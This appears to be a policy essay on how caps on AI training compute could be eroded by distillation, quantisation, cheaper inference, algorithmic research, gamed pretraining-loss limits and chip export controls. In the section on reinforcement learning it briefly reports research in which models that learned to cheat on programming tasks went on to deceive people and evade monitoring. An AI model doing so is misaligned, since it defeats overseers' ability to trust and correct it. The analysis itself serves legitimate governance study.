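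A weaker student gains less from a strong teacher. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on answers from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. The starting score is so low that part of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. On MATH, the student reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on plain questions and answers.

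### What a student loses

Developers usually judge a distilled model, or student, by its score on one main test. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that this score hides other changes. Earlier studies found that students differ from their teachers in how well they handle unusual inputs, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and which requests they refuse. A student may therefore have its teacher's skill at mathematics without its safeguards.

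Distillation also transfers factual knowledge poorly, because a small model has less room to store it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than the larger versions on recall tests. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of abilities. For broad ability, it guesses that distillation reduces compute severalfold but probably not tenfold, while Pistillo and Villalobos put the reduction at up to about tenfold. The savings can be much larger for a single narrow skill, so a ceiling meant to hold back one dangerous skill is easier to undermine through distillation than one meant to hold back general ability.

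### Why a student needs a teacher

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested students with fewer than a billion parameters on writing summaries. Some learned from a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and others from an ordinary model of the same size. The reasoning teacher scored 88.6 on a checklist and its students 75.1. The ordinary teacher scored 68.8 and its students 56.9, which was no better than the untrained student. The gap between the two groups of students was 18.2 points, nearly as large as the 19.8-point gap between their teachers.

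Another experiment suggests that distillation partly brings out ability that a student model already has. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities correct them. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested this method on mathematics problems. Distillation raised every student's average first-try score, but did not raise it on any test above the share of problems that the student could solve at least once in 32 or 48 tries before this training. The students were small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

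A student can sometimes outdo its teacher if it also learns from something else. Pistillo and Villalobos describe "kickstarting", in which a student learns from existing models and from rewards for its own attempts. In a 2018 experiment, a kickstarted student needed about a tenth of the steps to match a model trained from scratch, then beat that model's final performance by 42%. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) questions whether distillation during pretraining needs a strong teacher, and in one of its comparisons the student outscored its teacher on most tests. In both cases the student needs training beyond copying, which a ceiling can limit.

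If a ceiling stops everyone from training a stronger model, distillation can spread only the abilities that the ceiling permits. If the ceiling restricts only release, a company can use its unreleased model as a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a model above a compute threshold, keeps it off the market, and sells a student model that stays below the threshold. Outsiders can distil the stronger model only if they have access to it, and Epoch AI points out that leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

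### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits each, and the memory a model needs is

bytes = parameters × bits / 8

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 6.8 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB | 0.25 TB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 0.7 TB |

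The last row is the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026.

Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's parameters. For example, a simple 4-bit scheme could store the parameters 0.31, −0.72, 0.05 and 0.18 as whole numbers from −7 to 7, plus one shared scale of about 0.103. The stored numbers are 3, −7, 0 and 2, and multiplying them by the scale gives 0.31, −0.72, 0 and 0.21. With 2 bits, the same scheme can store only −1, 0 and 1, so the parameters become 0, −0.72, 0 and 0. Practical schemes are more sophisticated and use extra bits for the parts of the model where errors do most damage.

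Rounding a model's parameters to 4 bits seems to reduce its quality only slightly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates the loss at 1 to 3 points on the Intelligence Index, a combined test score published by the company Artificial Analysis. It estimates a slightly larger loss for a file that stores most parameters at about 2 bits and the sensitive ones at 8. On the same index, the best model that fits on a 128 GB laptop improved from 33 to 47 between October 2025 and May 2026, or about two points a month. If these estimates are right, the loss from rounding to 4 bits equals two to six weeks of progress at that rate.

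Some developers avoid even this loss. OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B in a 4-bit format, so people who download it run the same version that testers scored.

Quantisation adds no ability, so it cannot take a model past a capability limit, but it lets more people run an existing model. Its savings are also limited. Moving from 16 bits per parameter to 4 makes a model four times smaller, and even a single bit would make it only sixteen times smaller, whereas better algorithms can keep cutting costs year after year. By mid-2024, 4-bit files were already standard among people who run models at home, so they already have much of this saving.

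### Cheaper inference

A model's speed on a laptop depends mostly on how fast the machine can read the parameters from memory. A conventional model uses all of them for every token. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters requires reading about 40 GB per token. A recent high-end laptop can read 546 GB a second, which would allow at most 14 tokens a second, but users get 8 to 12.

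A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Much of the model is split into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them per token. gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, and it produces 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop. The whole model must still fit in memory. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token but takes up 80.8 GB, even with most parameters stored at about 2 bits each.

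More efficient attention saves memory in long answers. Attention is the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, for every earlier token. Epoch AI assumes that in a typical design these take about 6.6 GB for 8,000 tokens, and about 15 GB for the 20,000 tokens that a reasoning model may now write. Designers save memory by letting parts of the model share keys and values, or by storing compressed versions, as DeepSeek does. A fourfold reduction would cut the 15 GB to under 4 GB.

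A small model can also draft for a large one, a method called speculative decoding. The small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large one checks all the guesses in a single pass through its parameters. It accepts or rejects each guess by a rule that leaves its own probabilities unchanged, so the quality of the answers stays the same. If each guess has a probability a of passing and the small model drafts k tokens, each pass of the large model yields on average

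(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens for each reading of the large model's parameters instead of one.

*The Price of Progress* measured a fivefold to tenfold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given test score, and methods such as distillation and quantisation contributed to it. Their effect on a capability limit depends on how people use the savings. Users can get the same answers for less money, or they can spend the savings on longer reasoning, which raises the model's ability.

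### Buying ability with more inference

Longer reasoning usually gives better results. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives scores for one open-weight model, released in August 2026, at four settings, with the same parameters at each.

| Setting | Intelligence Index (version 5.0.2) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10 | 13.3 |
| Low effort | 16 | 19.7 |
| Medium effort | 18 | 23.3 |
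| Highest effort | 20 | 28.8 |

With reasoning off, the model is about average for its class, where the median score is 11. At the highest reasoning effort, it is among the leaders. A regulator who tested it only with reasoning off would record half the score that its users can get. Most of the gain comes from the first step up in effort, and each further step adds two points but takes several more minutes.

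Reasoning has also made the best models more capable. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

Using more compute for inference weakens a cap on training compute. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of the trade-off, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute could make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^28. For mathematics and coding, they suggest that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

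A developer pays for training once, but the user pays for this ability with every answer. Suppose an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent. The general exchange of training for inference would raise the price to between 10 cents and a dollar, and the larger exchange for mathematics and coding would raise it to between $100 and $1,000. Someone might pay that much for a proof or a way to break into a bank's computers, but not for help with an email. Dangerous uses that need this much inference would also need many chips, and *The Closing Window* notes that they might therefore be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

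Distillation can weaken that protection. A laboratory could run long reasoning once, collect the best answers, and train a model to produce them with less reasoning. *Solving Without Stopping* suggests what this might achieve, because its student models moved toward solving on the first try problems they had previously solved only once in dozens of tries. A capped model could then keep some of the ability that first required more inference. But no student got past what it could already do with many tries, which suggests a limit.

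### The delay before a frontier capability runs at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming graphics card to match the best AI performance. It first worked out the largest model that fits on the best card of the time, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which sold for under $2,500. The card holds about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, after allowing memory for attention and other overheads. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best open-weight models that fit on such a card and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the average gap between the lines.

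The gap was 7.4 months on GPQA, 7.3 months on another test of knowledge and reasoning, and 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but the small models were catching up there. Epoch AI summarises the gap as 6 to 12 months.

Results from 2026 fit that range. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 42 on the index, matching GPT-5 at medium effort about eight months after GPT-5 came out. In August, Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) noted that the model's successor scored one point less than open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the index with a harder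 version, so the same model scores only 20 in the table above.

Qwen3.5 and GPT-5 have equal overall scores but different strengths. Qwen3.5 scored 55 against GPT-5's 46 on tests where a model must carry out tasks by itself, but −42 against −10 on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. Artificial Analysis links this weakness on facts to Qwen3.5's small size and doubts that longer reasoning can fix it.

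The true delay is probably longer than the test scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to train for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that the lag of open models is almost twice as long as public tests show. If the same correction applies to models that run on gaming cards, the delay is one to two years.

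Open-weight models catch up with closed ones sooner if we include those too large for most people to run at home. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyberattack and defence, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October.

Models on local hardware can also handle a growing share of everyday questions. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a study of a million real questions to chatbots, which found that this share rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. These were single questions, so the result is weak evidence about the long tasks that worry governments most.

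If a cap stopped frontier models from improving, models that run on gaming graphics cards would gain most of the permitted capability within a year or two at the measured pace. After that, further gains would have to come from better training methods or longer reasoning.

### Training hardware and running hardware

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window*, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about 1 TB, which fits on a portable hard drive.

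DeepSeek-R1 took far more computation to train than it takes to answer a question. It uses 37 billion parameters to produce each token, at about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. Training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for more than 50 billion such answers. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need about 127 years to train the model but, with enough memory, could do the arithmetic for one answer in less than a tenth of a second.

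*The Closing Window* concludes that governments would find it much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control its use afterwards. Training takes place in a few large data centres. Controlling use would mean monitoring even small clusters, and no country could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. A ceiling on release therefore depends on the company keeping the model's parameters secure.

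Many people still lack access to even a small cluster. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that fewer people can use a model than the publication of its parameters suggests, because a small hospital, for example, may lack the memory, chips or staff. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would need 1.4 TB of memory, or about 44 gaming cards with 32 GB each, plus memory for attention. Smaller versions distilled from such a model usually reach ordinary users first.

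Many harmful uses do not need a frontier model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) studied more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given average score on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power behind past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, assuming that criminals used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He found that ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for any of these campaigns. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small would succeed in such campaigns.

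He also measured ordinary tasks, such as predicting protein structures and detecting spam, and each needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. A hardware limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate research and business.

People who run a model themselves also escape the safeguards that its developer keeps outside the model. DeepSeek's online service checks conversations with a separate filter, which people who download R1 don't get. In the company's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 8.5% of the responses were unsafe with the filter and 25.2% without it.

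## Where does research go when training is capped?

Distillation, quantisation and more efficient inference spread capabilities that already exist. A training cap undermines itself only if researchers keep finding better training methods while it is in force. That research needs computing power too, but the experiments behind a new method are usually far smaller than a frontier training run, so a cap on large runs may barely affect them.

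### What a discovery costs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining techniques behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that supports international limits on AI. For each technique, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

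The last column below converts his FLOP figures into running time on eight Nvidia H100 chips at their full speed of about 10^15 operations a second each, though real programs run slower.

| Technique | What it does | FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 | 19 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 | 1.4 hours |
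| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | Unknown | 37 minutes |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | 4.8 hours |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's memory among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 | Negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention faster, with the same result | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 22 hours |

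Barnett then counted how many of the 36 techniques researchers could still have developed under a cap by running the same experiments. They could have developed about half if a regulator had limited total operations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and also about half under a limit of eight H100s.

Caps on FLOP and caps on chips block different techniques. Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no FLOP to develop, because they produce mathematically identical results faster and could be tested without training a whole model. A cap on FLOP cannot stop that kind of research. But ZeRO's development used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so a cap on chips might have stopped it.

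Barnett thinks his method overstates the effect of a cap in one respect, because researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier or let their chips run for longer. He also thinks strong caps could push researchers toward techniques that take little compute to develop and work best in small systems. That would be induced erosion, but his data come from years when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute, so the data can't show whether it would happen.

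The figures also understate the compute that research takes, because published papers report the experiments that worked and leave out most of the failed attempts. If one idea in twenty succeeds and each attempt takes the same compute, finding the transformer took 8 × 10^20 FLOP, twenty times the figure in the table. Researchers often have to test a technique again on larger models, and Barnett left out most of that work. He also had no access to the methods that companies keep secret.

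The compute needed to discover new techniques is rising too. Among techniques that needed a significant number of operations, the FLOP used to discover each one grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median new technique in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps near those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute used to train frontier models in 2025. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on single training runs would not restrict such research, since one run at the ceiling would use as much compute as a hundred of these discoveries.

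### Gains that need scale

A technique may take little compute to discover and still help only in very large models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted techniques by whether they help at any scale or mainly at high compute. They measured the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute a model needs without the technique divided by the compute an equally good model needs with it.

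| Technique | Where it pays off | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Large scale | 20–50 |
| Mixture of experts | Large scale | About 7 |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones | Large scale | 4.8–7 |
| LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention together | Any scale | Up to 3.5 |

The transformer's figure comes from the paper that introduced it. The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a small transformer did as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a 23-fold gain. A larger transformer matched another system with about a fiftieth of that system's compute.

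Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests on language models with up to about 165 million parameters. The three any-scale techniques gave the 3.5-fold gain in the table. The scale-dependent techniques made the smallest models worse and brought the larger ones about level with the baseline. That fits the theory, but the tested models were too small for the scale-dependent techniques to help, so the evidence for those techniques' large gains comes from other people's models.

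Based on this, Henry Josephson, one of the paper's co-authors, guessed in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that scale-dependent techniques account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The share depends on how one counts. Gains from different techniques tend to multiply, and the three scale-dependent ones in the table multiply to between 670 and 2,450. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling alike, the 3.5-fold gain from the other techniques is about a seventh of the total, still a minority. This figure is more useful here because the time until a forbidden ability can be trained under a compute ceiling also depends on the logarithm of efficiency. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a similar view when they could account for most of their 22,000-fold gain only by looking at how methods behave as compute increases.

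The transformer has the largest gain in the table, yet its developers needed less compute than eight H100s can supply in an afternoon. Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers often first find scale-dependent techniques in small experiments. A cap on large runs would therefore still allow many of these discoveries, but it would prevent researchers from learning how much a new method helps at scale and from using it there.

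Researchers can sometimes guess the first of these. Tom Davidson objected to Josephson that they can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can afford few frontier-size runs. Josephson replied that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is tiny next to GPT-4's training run but far beyond the reach of most independent researchers, and he thinks it is big enough to reveal a promising technique. If he is right, a cap that still allowed laboratories to run mid-sized experiments would barely slow research, while one that limited them to eight chips would keep them from finding some of the best methods.

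### When AI does the research

People made the discoveries in these catalogues, but AI now does a growing share of the work. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their finding that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4.

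Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

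If AI supplies 80% of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, then without its help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a rule against AI-run research would remove most of the speed-up but leave the rate at which efficiency was already improving before 2026.

A cap on the size of training runs would not reduce a laboratory's research labour, because the laboratory could keep using its existing models as researchers. They can write code and run experiments all day, so the supply of research labour would grow even though the largest runs did not. The main shortage would then be chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu found that estimates vary widely, from labour replacing those chips easily to hardly replacing them at all.

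Dario Amodei has written that leading AI companies often find efficiency gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about 2-fold and very occasionally about 10-fold. Four 1.2-fold gains combine to slightly more than 2-fold. A computer can check most of the small gains by testing whether the new program trains a model to the same loss with less compute. AI systems doing research would therefore probably help a capped laboratory more with small improvements than with finding another advance like the transformer.

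### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers directly limit the quality of their pretrained models. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, meaning better prediction of text, so companies can use prediction quality as a common measure no matter how much of their research AI does. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Developers would commit not to cross an agreed level, based on loss and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

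He expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss (log-perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss was between 0.86 and 0.90 when it began falling faster in February 2026, and it keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.70 in the spring of 2027. It would take longer if the recent fall is a one-off, as gw suspects.

Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's losses in reply, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. He compared four OpenAI models. A Sina Finance column, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢?* (2026), gives their losses, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”,Anthropic回应:只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's index.

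| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed never to go below 0.89, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss about 0.027 lower. At that rate, a developer relying on pretraining alone would have needed to cut the loss by about 0.06 to gain the 22 points that separate o3 from GPT-4o. OpenAI's loss was falling by 0.022 a year before 2026, so that cut would have taken more than two and a half years. This rough estimate rests on one pair of models, and the score gained for a given cut in loss may change at higher scores.

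OpenAI's history is the closest thing to a test of the proposal. Its pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz concludes that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup began at about the same time as the turn to reinforcement learning.

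A loss limit may still slow progress. The index tracks the best model from any company, and Anthropic's pretraining improved during this period. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was also new, so labs may have made the easy gains first. Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with unchanged loss gained ability about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, which suggests that a loss limit might halve the pace of progress.

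Progress at half the pace might still defeat the limit's purpose. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then build stronger ones despite the limit.

### The push toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. There, a model learns whatever earns a reward, so a badly designed task may teach it to cheat. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Sina Finance cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade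 monitoring in situations outside their training.

Redirecting research this way would also make restricted abilities cheaper for outsiders. Anyone can download an open-weight model and apply reinforcement learning to it without paying for a pretraining run, as DeepSeek did with one of Alibaba's models. If better reinforcement learning methods leaked from companies under a loss limit, small developers could use them immediately. Leaked pretraining methods would help small developers less, because they would still have to pay for a large run.

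Companies already have strong reasons to invest in reinforcement learning, and they turned to it without any limit in force. A cap on training would push much more research into it only if pretraining now absorbs effort that would otherwise go there. That seems more likely than it would have two years ago, because OpenAI's loss is falling so quickly in 2026.

Kaplan does not reject limits. He would track three things in addition to loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica thinks the share of model development done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

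### How to fake a bad score

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that never writes the letter Z. It would be almost as useful as any other model, but its perplexity would be infinite, because a single probability of zero makes the average loss infinite.

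An auditor would notice that trick, but a milder version could work. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to some rare category, and a company trains its model to give those tokens a probability of 10^−10. Each then has a loss of 23 instead of about 0.9, so the average loss rises by 0.022. That would hide a year of OpenAI's progress at its pace before 2026, or about seven weeks at the recent pace. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and perhaps train the model further to bring out the hidden capability.

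Some cases would be hard to judge even if companies were honest. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a developer trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or changes how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each giving it a probability whose negative logarithm is 120. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, and the second is already below the level at which Pachocki expects transformative abilities.

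Davidmanheim attributes this difference between the two companies to Anthropic using many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of words or characters instead of tokens would correct it, and OpenAI employees told him such adjustments are easy. He thinks companies would find loss harder to game than most other measures of ability. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch flagrant cheating and to improve the rules over time.

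### Unused progress

Even if companies followed a loss limit honestly, they would build up an overhang of unused pretraining methods, which can leave society less time to adapt to stronger systems. Suppose a company's efficiency triples every year, its chips stay the same, and a limit holds its model at today's level for two years. Once the limit ends, the company needs six months to train a model that uses everything it has learned.

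| Effective compute relative to today | No limit | Two-year limit, lifted at once | Two-year limit, lifted in yearly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Year 1 | Year 2.5 | Year 2.5 |
| 9 times | Year 2 | Year 2.5 | Year 3.5 |

If the limit ends all at once, the company could release the weaker of the two models a year and a half late and the stronger one only six months late. Both would be ready at the same time, and the company skips the weaker one. People lose the year they would have had to find the weaker model's faults before the stronger one appeared. If the regulator lifts the limit in steps, both models arrive a year and a half late and the year between them remains.

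Whether the sudden version does harm depends on which period matters more. Lifland and colleagues argue that time matters more when AI is more capable, because the risks are greater and stronger systems can help with safety research. But two years without new models would give auditors and regulators time to prepare, if they used it.

Theft makes the overhang worse. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that if China stole the unused algorithms, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. A thief in year 2 of the example could train a model with nine times today's effective compute. The thief could have stolen the same methods without the limit, so this is baseline erosion. But the limit puts the thief well ahead of every company that obeyed it, instead of only catching up with the company that was robbed.

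### Limiting research instead of models

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Larsen and Lifland belong to, prefers to limit the compute that companies spend on improving AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how this would work. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the hours and type of chip, and classify the job by whether it helps make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them.

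Their definition of capabilities work covers training stronger models, experimenting on algorithms and data, producing training data, and running AI systems inside the company to assist with any of these. A company couldn't avoid the cap by replacing human researchers with AI ones, because the chips running the AI researchers would count toward it.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work before the rule and 20% after it. Much of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from about a fifth to about half, and some goes to safety research and systems that check for misuse. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to set up something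 more durable.

Simple arithmetic supports a delay of that size. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. The leading companies' spending on compute is growing three- to fourfold a year, so the cut sets their research compute back 13 to 16 months. The delay is of fixed length, because research compute would then resume growing along with the total. Barnett's trends suggest that the reduced share would still allow a great many experiments.

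The definition also matters for the accuracy of the audit. Dean and Larsen concede on the proposal's website (2026) that their basic auditing method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but say that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Companies could also move research to outside firms or label it as safety work.

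A third approach limits which models may do research. Under a deployment lag, companies could use only models above a certain age to improve AI, and under a freeze, only models below a certain ability. Lifland and colleagues suggest a lag of nine months. In their modelling, this lag allows faster progress than a compute cap at low levels of ability and slower progress at high levels, where AI contributes most to research. The lag also has more effect if AI research is about to accelerate sharply, so people who doubt that it will should find the rule easy to accept.

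The three limits leave different kinds of research open and leave different things unused.

| Limit | What can still improve | What builds up unused |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning, inference, cheaper ways to reach the permitted loss | Pretraining methods |
| Share of compute for capabilities work | Anything researchers can find with fewer experiments | Chips that companies could return to research |
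| Age of the models used for research | Anything human researchers and older AI can find | Stronger models that companies have trained but may not use for research |

A loss limit allows the most efficiency research. A company that isn't allowed to lower its loss further can still profit from reaching the permitted loss with less compute, and someone else could use the same method to reach a lower loss. The compute cap makes this research harder by leaving fewer chips for experiments, although it also gives researchers a reason to prefer methods they can test with little compute. The lag slows research only to the extent that newer models would have helped human researchers.

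Even a complete halt to training would not end efficiency gains. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a temporary rule made companies spend all their compute on serving customers, human engineers would keep making inference more efficient. Companies might also stockpile training data before the rule took effect.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and would ideally have both. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag has more effect later. Lifland and Dean are unsure enough of the ranking to back whichever is easier to get adopted.

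Larsen and colleagues rank a loss limit below these but would still welcome it. It would slow progress for a time, and the overhang might never cause a sudden jump if the limit lasted or companies relaxed it gradually. The limit would not cover reinforcement learning, but they do not see that as a reason to reject it. The danger is that companies would adopt it and feel excused from doing more, but they think the benefit of having any common standard, to which companies could later add other limits, probably outweighs that danger.

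Stein-Perlman disagrees, partly because nobody knows how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Pachocki's milestone depends on such evidence, and his proposal does not specify who would judge when companies had reached it. Larsen and colleagues would support the limit only if a reasonable third party made that judgement. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms, which would mean regulating efficiency research.

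## Did chip export controls make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

US export controls, which have restricted Chinese laboratories' hardware since October 2022, are the nearest thing to an experiment on a compute ceiling. Because they limit hardware and not AI capability, any efficiency gains they caused that undermine them should be easier to find than under a cap on capability.

### What Washington restricted

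In August 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its A100 and H100 to China, and on 7 October the Commerce Department issued general rules. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that those rules limited a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links, and sold it in China until the department tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia then sold the H20, a weaker chip for training, until Washington blocked that too in April 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide framework covering chips and the parameters of the most advanced closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration rescinded it in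 May, before its main requirements took effect.

Policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the legal basis. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, and sales face a 25% tariff and a cap on volume. But according to the compliance firm Timewell, Chinese customs then stopped the chips. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences to ship AI chips to third-party data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, so that Chinese customers cannot simply rent computing power there.

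### How DeepSeek trained V3

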